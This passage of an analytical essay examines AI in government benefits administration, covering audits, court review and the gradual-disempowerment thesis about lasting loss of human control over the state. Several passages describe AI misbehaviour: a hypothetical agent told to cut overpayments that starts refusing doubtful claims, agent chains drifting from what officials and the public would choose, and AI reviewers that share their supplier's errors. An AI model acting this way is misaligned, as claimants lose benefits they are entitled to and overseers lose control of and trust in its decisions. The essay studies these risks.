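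If the agency goes ahead with the model and it rejects a claim from Omar, who looks after a brother with schizophrenia, he cannot win simply by telling the court that AI is unreliable. But he can use the 110 claims in the dossier to argue that the model undervalues his kind of care. If the dispute is about whether the statute counts supervision as care, the judge decides independently under *Loper Bright*. If the error is in the model, the court could order the agency to correct it and reconsider the affected claims without changing anyone else's payments. The correction would also apply to future claims like Omar's, including those of people who never appealed.

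### Who checks the auditor?

Omar's case depends on whether someone sorted the results by type of illness. If the auditor had compared only men with women and young people with old, the dossier would make the system look good, and the court would presume it was reasonable. The judge would then be relying on an auditor, and perhaps on AI tools the auditor used, without being able to check either.

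Such checks have failed before. The Ombudsman's 2017 report helped ministers defend Robodebt, and the American veterans' board reassured Congress with its lenient quality reviews. A court that deferred to either check would have protected a bad system.

Caputo replies partly by dividing the work among several bodies. Agencies would have their own audit units, outside auditors such as the Government Accountability Office would also check them, and a central office would examine the systems with the greatest impact. After *Slaughter*, it may be hard to protect an auditor inside the executive branch from dismissal, so the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, looks like a better choice than most.

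His stronger reply is that judges already depend on experts they can't check. A judge can't know what a claims examiner was thinking, and the written reasons for a refusal may not be the real ones. People could at least compare an audit with later results, and stop trusting an auditor who approved a model that went on to make many mistakes. Other AI systems could also examine every decision instead of a small sample, and he points out that the usual alternative is no review at all.

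This reply is weaker in Omar's case because, as with Rosa's disability claim, no later event will show whether the refusal was right. Auditors would need several experts to judge the test cases, which costs much more than comparing the model with the agency's old decisions. AI reviewers may not be independent, since any that come from the same supplier as the model they check could make the same mistakes.

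Caputo accepts that his plan could fail, because it works only if the cost of checking grows more slowly than the complexity of government. Otherwise, he writes, the dossier will become another layer of paperwork. One audit can cover 200,000 claims, which is promising, but the agency would have to keep repeating the work if a supplier replaced its model every few months.

Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, argues that people's acceptance of a system's authority depends on more than good performance. They also want to know who made its rules, to get reasons they can follow, and to have a real chance of getting a decision reconsidered. An audit could show that the carer's model is accurate without showing that anyone with public authority chose its standards. Published principles, a short letter with plain reasons and an accessible appeal could meet much of this need, and the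 dossier could supply some of the material for them. Abiri does not demand a full account of every calculation.

Letting claimants run their own audits may be the best protection against a weak one. Caputo would allow courts to give a challenger's experts confidential access to a supplier's secrets. Omar's expert could then rerun the 2,000 claims and sort them by illness, even if the auditor never had. The subpostmasters needed similar access to expose Horizon, and they got it only after hundreds of them sued together. A claimant on a carer's benefit would need a rule granting access and somebody to pay the expert.

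## Could the shift end in a lasting loss of human control over government?

An audit or an appeal helps people only if the government has some reason to act on the result. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al.) explains how AI could weaken that reason without a coup or any AI system trying to seize power.

Kulveit and colleagues think people could permanently lose influence over the state, as well as over the economy and culture. They argue that governments serve people partly because they need them as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and that governments will need people less as AI does more of this work. Elections, parliaments and courts would continue but have less effect. Competition and the promise of savings would keep governments adopting AI even if they disliked where it led. The economy, culture and the state would also stop correcting one another's failures, because people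 would be losing influence over all three at once. Some steps in this argument have much better support than others.

### Why do governments serve people?

Democracies respond to people through elections and public consultation, but Kulveit and colleagues suspect that a government's practical need for its people matters even more. No government can force everybody to obey all the time, so even tax collection depends on most people cooperating. Even a dictator needs police officers, who may refuse orders to shoot. A country that wants a productive economy needs educated workers, and one that wants a motivated army has to give soldiers something worth defending. Kulveit and colleagues think this need helped bring about public education, wider voting rights, and the change from dictatorship to democracy in South Korea and Taiwan.

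But rulers who need people do not always listen to them. Agustina Paglayan's *Education or Indoctrination?* (2022), which Kulveit and colleagues cite, argues that governments often expanded schooling to teach obedience after outbreaks of mass violence.

Retired people are another awkward case because they do little paid work and no military service, yet pensions are among the largest items in the budgets of most rich democracies. Pensioners vote, and most workers have ageing parents and expect to retire themselves. So the vote can protect people whose labour the state does not need, at least while they have allies whose labour it does need. Nobody knows whether voting rights would protect people as well if the state needed hardly anyone's labour.

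### The comparison with oil-funded states

Kulveit and colleagues look for an answer in rentier states, whose governments get most of their income from sources such as oil rather than from taxes. People who pay little tax have less reason to demand a say in government spending, and rulers can use the oil money to keep the army and the elite loyal.

Political scientists disagree about how much oil hinders democracy. Michael Ross compared 113 countries in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) and found that those relying on oil exports tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) that oil countries differ from others in many other ways. They followed individual countries over time, some back to the nineteenth century, and found that growing reliance on oil and minerals did not generally make a country less democratic.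 Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that foreign companies had kept much of the oil profit until the 1970s, and that after governments took control of it, oil did make dictatorships less likely to become democracies.

Norway found its first large oil field in 1969 and remained a democracy. Oil therefore seems more likely to keep dictators in power than to undo established democracies, which is encouraging for countries that already hold free elections. But although oil revenue replaced some of Norwegians' taxes, the government still needed them as teachers, soldiers and police officers. AI could eventually replace their work as well.

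The comparison also suggests a problem with taxing AI use. *Position* (2026), which proposes a "token tax", urges governments to adopt one before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. But a tax that raised enough money would itself free the government from relying on citizens' work. Kulveit and colleagues describe this problem as shifting the burden. Redistribution can make up for lost wages, but it leaves people dependent on a government that could stop the payments.

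### How much less do governments need people?

Governments depend on people for tax revenue about as much as ever. Individual income taxes and payroll taxes supplied more than four-fifths of US federal revenue in 2024, according to the Congressional Budget Office. Kulveit and colleagues report that labour's share of the American economy has stayed at around 60 per cent for over a century. They expect AI to break this pattern because earlier machines took over narrow tasks and freed people to do more complicated ones, while AI could take over the complicated ones too. Automated benefits offices are not evidence for this forecast, which is about the whole economy.

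Some governments already need fewer officials. Danish agencies make most decisions on sickness benefits and farm subsidies without an official, but they still depend on taxpayers. A government can therefore replace most of its clerks long before it stops needing taxpayers. This matters mainly because clerks can refuse orders or report abuses.

### When institutions keep their form but lose their effect

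Kulveit and colleagues expect politicians to ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the law already is. They would still vote, but might understand less and less of what they were voting for. *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* (Schneier and Sanders, 2025) lists some early examples. In 2023, the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, passed the first law written entirely by AI. The French government built a model to help its parliament consider amendments, and about a fifth of staff in American state legislatures soon reported using AI.

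This does not prove that legislators have lost influence. Schneier and Sanders would rather see a legislator draft a bill with AI she controls than with a company's lobbyists. Her position weakens only if she cannot tell whether the draft does what she wanted.

*The Chancellor Trap* (2026) compares AI to a royal secretariat that gains power by deciding what the ruler sees and drafting what the ruler signs. It cites Robodebt, arguing that the automated system kept people's suffering from reaching the Cabinet. The record only partly supports this, because although the software made debts hard to challenge, officials left income averaging out of the Cabinet proposal and kept the tribunal's rulings quiet.

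A tribunal can also lose authority without the public losing control. When Australia's Parliament stops a tribunal from setting somebody's disability budget, the power passes to a government that voters can remove. This is bad for people who needed a hearing, but it may give elected politicians more control over spending. The move from judges to software becomes disempowerment in Kulveit and colleagues' sense only if elected politicians also lose control of the software.

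### Do governments have to keep adopting AI?

Competition could put governments that limit their use of AI at a disadvantage. Kulveit and colleagues quote MacInnes and colleagues, who argue that when states compete, "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people". If some countries limited AI to protect their citizens' influence, the countries that didn't might become the richest and strongest while their citizens had the least influence.

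This is plausible for armies, but a benefits office has no competitor to take its claimants. It does face a tight budget, but voters can choose to pay for more staff. Agencies may also gain little from AI that they have already bought. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) mentions a tax department whose software identified fraudulent firms. Inspectors confirmed that the firms did not exist, but the department acted on the findings slowly and inconsistently because it had no clear process for doing so.

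Such delays are central to a rival view of AI. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet, and argue that its use in high-stakes work lags far behind its invention. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan restated the position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They accept that AI will transform society but expect the pace to depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on progress in AI's capabilities. They regard institutions as an important source of stability that also needs serious reform.

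If they are right, governments have more time to notice mistakes and change course. But slow change is consistent with Kulveit and colleagues' thesis, which is about gradual change. American courts and legislatures took about sixty years to move much of the courts' work to agencies, and the transfer was still very hard to undo.

### Could elections and protest correct the state?

People usually expect one part of society to restrain another. A government can regulate a company that becomes too powerful, and voters can replace a government that fails to do so. But companies can also influence governments and voters. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of the tobacco industry, which spent decades using its money to shape government policy and public opinion. AI companies could use their growing wealth in the same way, at a time when workers were losing the power to strike.

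In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička objects that this argument includes only the feedback that makes things worse. People who lose jobs or status organise against whatever they blame, and Jedlička expects serious conflict between groups who depend on the AI industry and groups who lose from it. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023, partly over AI. Jedlička also expects the European Union, China and the United States to diverge because their institutions are so different. That makes a uniform worldwide loss of control less likely.

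Jedlička's historical examples are weaker evidence that resistance works. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers did so in the early 1830s, but he acknowledges that the direct effects were often short-lived. The British government sent troops against the textile workers. Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI could make such suppression much easier by predicting and stopping unrest, so a lot depends on whether people organise before governments have that ability.

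People also still have elections. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal responsibility for AI agents, replies to Kulveit and colleagues that people will keep the power to vote and regulate. They could ban AI from critical sectors, or require developers to train it in varied ways so that systems do not all share the same goals. Australians voted in a new government in May 2022, and it set up the Royal Commission into Robodebt within months. The Dutch childcare scandal led to a government's resignation, an apology from the judges and compensation.

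These corrections are good evidence that democracies can still recover from bad automated administration, though they came after years of harm and other scandals may remain hidden. The corrections also depended on lawyers who brought test cases, officials who gave evidence, and investigators who could read old emails. A future inquiry might find that AI systems had written most of the advice and that no official remembered the reasons for it.

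The Oxford economist Carvalho (2025) treats a collapse of democratic institutions after human-level AI as a "tail risk", an unlikely but very damaging outcome, and also considers a future of abundance and greater freedom. Describing the danger as a tail risk is reasonable, but none of the evidence supports a precise probability.

### Who would hold the lost authority?

If people lost control of government, someone or something else might gain it. Suppose a country's refusal rate for a disability benefit rises from 40 to 60 per cent in one month, although Parliament has not changed the law. The rise could have several explanations.

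| Who gained control | What happened | How people could reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| A political leader | A minister ordered stricter instructions for the software | Sue, or vote the government out |
| A vendor | The supplier installed a new model that happens to be stricter | Enforce the contract or find another supplier |
| Nobody | A new source of data interacted badly with an old threshold | Trace the cause, then find an official with the power to fix it |
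| AI systems | An agent told to reduce overpayments started refusing doubtful claims | Change its goal, if officials notice and can still do so |

A claimant would see the same refusal letter in every case. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) treats the people, the state, companies and AI as separate holders of power. It warns that governments have used crises to take emergency powers that bypass normal democratic checks, and that AI would make those powers much more effective.

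### A leader whose officials cannot refuse

In the United States, the president is gaining more control over officials while agencies adopt AI, and Caputo connects the two developments. The federal inventory lists 3,611 uses of AI. In February 2025, the president ordered agencies to prepare for large staff cuts. A year later, a new rule created Schedule Policy/Career, a category of career posts whose holders the government can dismiss without the usual procedures or appeals. An executive order put the category into effect in June 2026. The Office of Personnel Management had estimated that it would cover about 50,000 posts, or 2 per cent of the federal workforce. *Trump v. Slaughter* also made it easier for the president to dismiss the leaders of independent agencies.

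Together, these changes could make it easier for a president to carry out an order that officials think is wrong. They do not show that the government dismissed officials to replace them with software. Many of the reported uses of AI may be minor, and the inventory does not record whose work each one took over.

The law professors Hartzog and Silbey (2025), in *How AI Destroys Institutions*, argue that officials' ability to refuse is a check on power. They cite Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who in 1983 judged that an early-warning system's alert about American missiles was false and did not report an attack. Whistleblowers and officials who contradict their superiors also take personal risks. According to Hartzog and Silbey, an AI system has nothing to lose and no reason of its own to challenge an order. Some governments may see this as an advantage. Kulveit and colleagues note that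 AI systems, if successfully controlled, would not take bribes, build rival power bases or challenge authority out of conviction.

Refusal can also harm democracy, since an official can obstruct the lawful policies of an elected government. The Trump administration used this concern to justify the new job category. Officials also refuse less often than one might hope. Weber thought a bureaucracy would serve almost any ruler, and the officials who ran Robodebt kept it going after lawyers warned them about it.

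Developers can train an AI system to refuse unlawful orders, and it might do so more reliably than a frightened official. But whoever controls its training or instructions could end those refusals in every office on the same day. The departure of 279 immigration judges, by contrast, took two years, and outsiders could count how many had left.

### Vendors

The companies that supply AI could gain authority without seeking it. According to Schneier and Sanders, the agency that runs Medicare, the American health programme for older and disabled people, set up a scheme that pays vendors for using AI to reject requests for care deemed wasteful. They point out that a government could use the same technology to approve necessary care faster. The agency therefore made the main policy choice. But if it cannot check how a vendor decides which care is wasteful, the vendor is making part of the policy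 too.

*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) goes further, arguing that AI is becoming part of how states carry out their basic functions, in ways that law and citizens cannot control. It adds that some of the people behind the technology have openly said they want to replace the state. However, their ambition is not evidence of success, and governments can still ban a product, cancel a contract or nationalise a company.

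They would find this harder if they depended on the same few companies for both their software and their revenue. A government that taxed AI profits instead of wages might need only three or four very large taxpayers. The comparison with oil is limited here, because a state can own an oil field, while an AI company can threaten to move or to withdraw its services.

### Rule by Nobody

In *On Violence* (1970), Hannah Arendt called bureaucracy "rule by Nobody", meaning a system of offices so complicated that no person in it is responsible for the result. She thought this could be the worst kind of tyranny, because nobody is left to answer for what the government does. She was writing about offices full of people, so the problem can arise without AI.

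In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), the philosopher John Danaher explained how algorithms could further weaken human control over government. He uses "algocracy" to mean government in which algorithms limit people's opportunities to take part in decisions or understand them. His argument builds on David Estlund's work about rule by experts. If some people know which policies would work best, giving them power might produce better results, but others could still reasonably object to obeying experts whose reasoning they cannot assess. Danaher replaces the experts with algorithms, whose decisions may be both more accurate and harder for anyone to understand.

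Danaher considers two responses. A society could resist by refusing to use such systems, but it would lose their benefits. It could instead accommodate them, for example by having people review the results, but people cannot properly review a system that is useful because it finds patterns they cannot find. He doubts that either response would work without sacrificing something people value.

His argument is strongest for choices about values, such as where to set the threshold that decided Rosa's disability claim, because no test of accuracy can settle them. Even for these choices, a government can often avoid Rule by Nobody by naming an official who must defend them. But an official who signs for thousands of results she cannot examine may serve only to take the blame.

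### AI systems

Authority could also pass to AI systems themselves. Kulveit and colleagues think this could happen even if no machine were hostile. One agent might decide claims, another might check the decisions, and a third might summarise their work for a minister who approves whatever it recommends. Each agent could follow its instructions while the system as a whole drifted towards outcomes that neither the minister nor the public would have chosen. In some small cases, people already approve software's proposals without real control, but there are no examples of AI systems directing a whole government.

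AI company leaders argued in November 2026 about whether people should ever give AI this kind of power. Axios reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will give decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. The heads of OpenAI and of Meta's AI work said humans should stay in charge. According to Newsweek, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to suggest that he favoured surrendering human free will. He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and distinguished AI governing society from AI completing a task such as driving a car.

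That distinction is hard to apply to administration. Deciding one disability claim is a task, but a system that decides every claim, using thresholds no person has considered, sets policy for the country.

### Could AI make the state too weak?

Bullock and colleagues warn that governments could also fail in the opposite direction. They draw on the "narrow corridor" described by the economist Daron Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson, in which the state and society are both strong and keep each other in balance. A state that becomes too strong is a "despotic Leviathan", and one that becomes too weak to govern is an "absent Leviathan".

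The paper defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or beats the top tenth of skilled adults across a wide range of mental tasks. Such AI could replace officials' discretion in individual cases, turn whole agencies into system-level bureaucracies, and change how citizens' views reach the government. It could let a state watch and control people far more closely. But companies and other groups could use it to become more capable than the state, and people might stop seeing the state as legitimate.

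The flood of AI-written claims at Australia's Fair Work Commission is a small example of how people with AI can strain a public body that has not kept up. A simple ban on AI in government might prevent some abuses by the state, but it could also leave agencies unable to deal with companies that use AI against them. Bullock and colleagues recommend combining AI with meaningful human oversight, privacy technology and new ways for citizens to take part.

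### What would make the loss irreversible?

Suppose a party wins an election after promising that a trained officer will again decide every disability claim. The country has 200,000 claims a year and needs 400 officers to handle them. Training takes two years, and each experienced officer can train four new ones at a time. If the agency has kept 100 experienced officers, it will have 500 after two years. If it has kept only ten, it will have 50 after two years and 250 after four, and it will not have enough until six years have passed. By then the party will probably have faced another election.

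Hartzog and Silbey worry about this kind of lost expertise. Staff pass on much of what they know to the people who replace them, and that stops if software replaces them instead. Hartzog and Silbey also argue that AI hides choices people should debate and isolates people from one another. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) describes a similar danger in industry, where companies that stop hiring beginners may later have no experts. People may even stop training for a job before any AI can do it, because they expect AI to take it.

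Hartzog and Silbey call current AI a "death sentence" for civic institutions. In a review for Jotwell, a site about legal scholarship, Paul Horwitz quotes the response of Andrew Perlman, a law school dean, "compared to…what?" Perlman thinks Hartzog and Silbey compare real AI with idealised institutions. A person who cannot afford a lawyer has to choose between imperfect help from AI and no help. This is a fair objection to the claim that AI always damages institutions, but the concern about expertise remains, because even a mediocre office may contain the only people who know how to do the work. The training example suggests that losing expertise would make recovery slow rather than impossible.

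Agencies' dependence on each other's systems would add to the delay. Dutch agencies already pass income data and decisions along a chain, so replacing one system can disrupt several others. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) argues that officials often defend a flawed automated system even as evidence of harm grows, and treat public criticism as a challenge to their authority.

Jedlička uses railway gauges to explain such lock-in. The United States once had more than twenty incompatible gauges, and each was expensive to change once a company had laid the track. But railroads in the American South changed the gauge of thousands of miles of track over two days in 1886. Dependence can therefore be reversed if people understand the system well enough to plan the change and can agree to make it.

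People would have more difficulty keeping control of government if only machines could read the rules. Kulveit and colleagues imagine AI systems writing laws so complicated that people need other AI systems to explain them. The rules for Dutch child benefit became virtually untraceable even in ordinary software. Caputo is more hopeful, suggesting that AI could explain complicated government decisions to courts and the public at much lower cost. Both could happen. An AI explanation does much more to help people keep control if they can test it against real cases, or compare it with one from an independent system, than if they have to take it on trust.

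None of these problems would necessarily make the loss of control permanent. A determined government could retrain staff, replace suppliers and rewrite the rules, although this might take ten years. The greatest danger is a government that can ignore an election and no longer needs people to enforce its orders. Soldiers and police officers have sometimes refused to protect governments that ignored elections. Automating their work would therefore do more to make the loss irreversible than automating any number of benefits offices.

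### What could people measure?

Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how complicated laws have become, how much AI takes part in legal and security work, and how well democratic mechanisms still influence results. These measures are fairly vague, but a country could make them more specific for public administration.

| Measure | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Time between a change in the law and a change in the software | The delay grows |
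| Share of successful challenges after which the agency also corrects similar cases | The share falls |
| Accuracy of staff who decide a sample of cases without the software | Accuracy falls from year to year |
| Time and money needed to replace the main supplier | Both rise |
| Share of government revenue that comes from taxing people's work | The share falls |

Some of these figures already exist. In Australia, for example, software kept cancelling unemployment payments for 27 months after the law changed. One long delay could be due to ordinary incompetence, so the trend across many agencies would be more informative.

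Researchers have also tried to measure the overall balance of power between state and society. *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026) uses language models to score how powerful each has been throughout a country's history. The United States stays in the corridor, while China leaves it after 1949 and Iran after 1979. These results match Acemoglu and Robinson's own classifications, but the models may have learned those classifications from their book or discussions of it. The scores are also far too broad to show whether a tribunal can still correct a wrong decision.

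Testing whether people could still take over from AI is more useful than measuring only the share of decisions AI makes. That share could rise while ministers and courts gained better control, if they used AI to check the results. To test its staff, an agency could give them 500 randomly chosen files a year to decide without the software, and have independent experts judge the results. This would cost little for an agency with 200,000 claims, and it would keep some officials practiced at deciding them.
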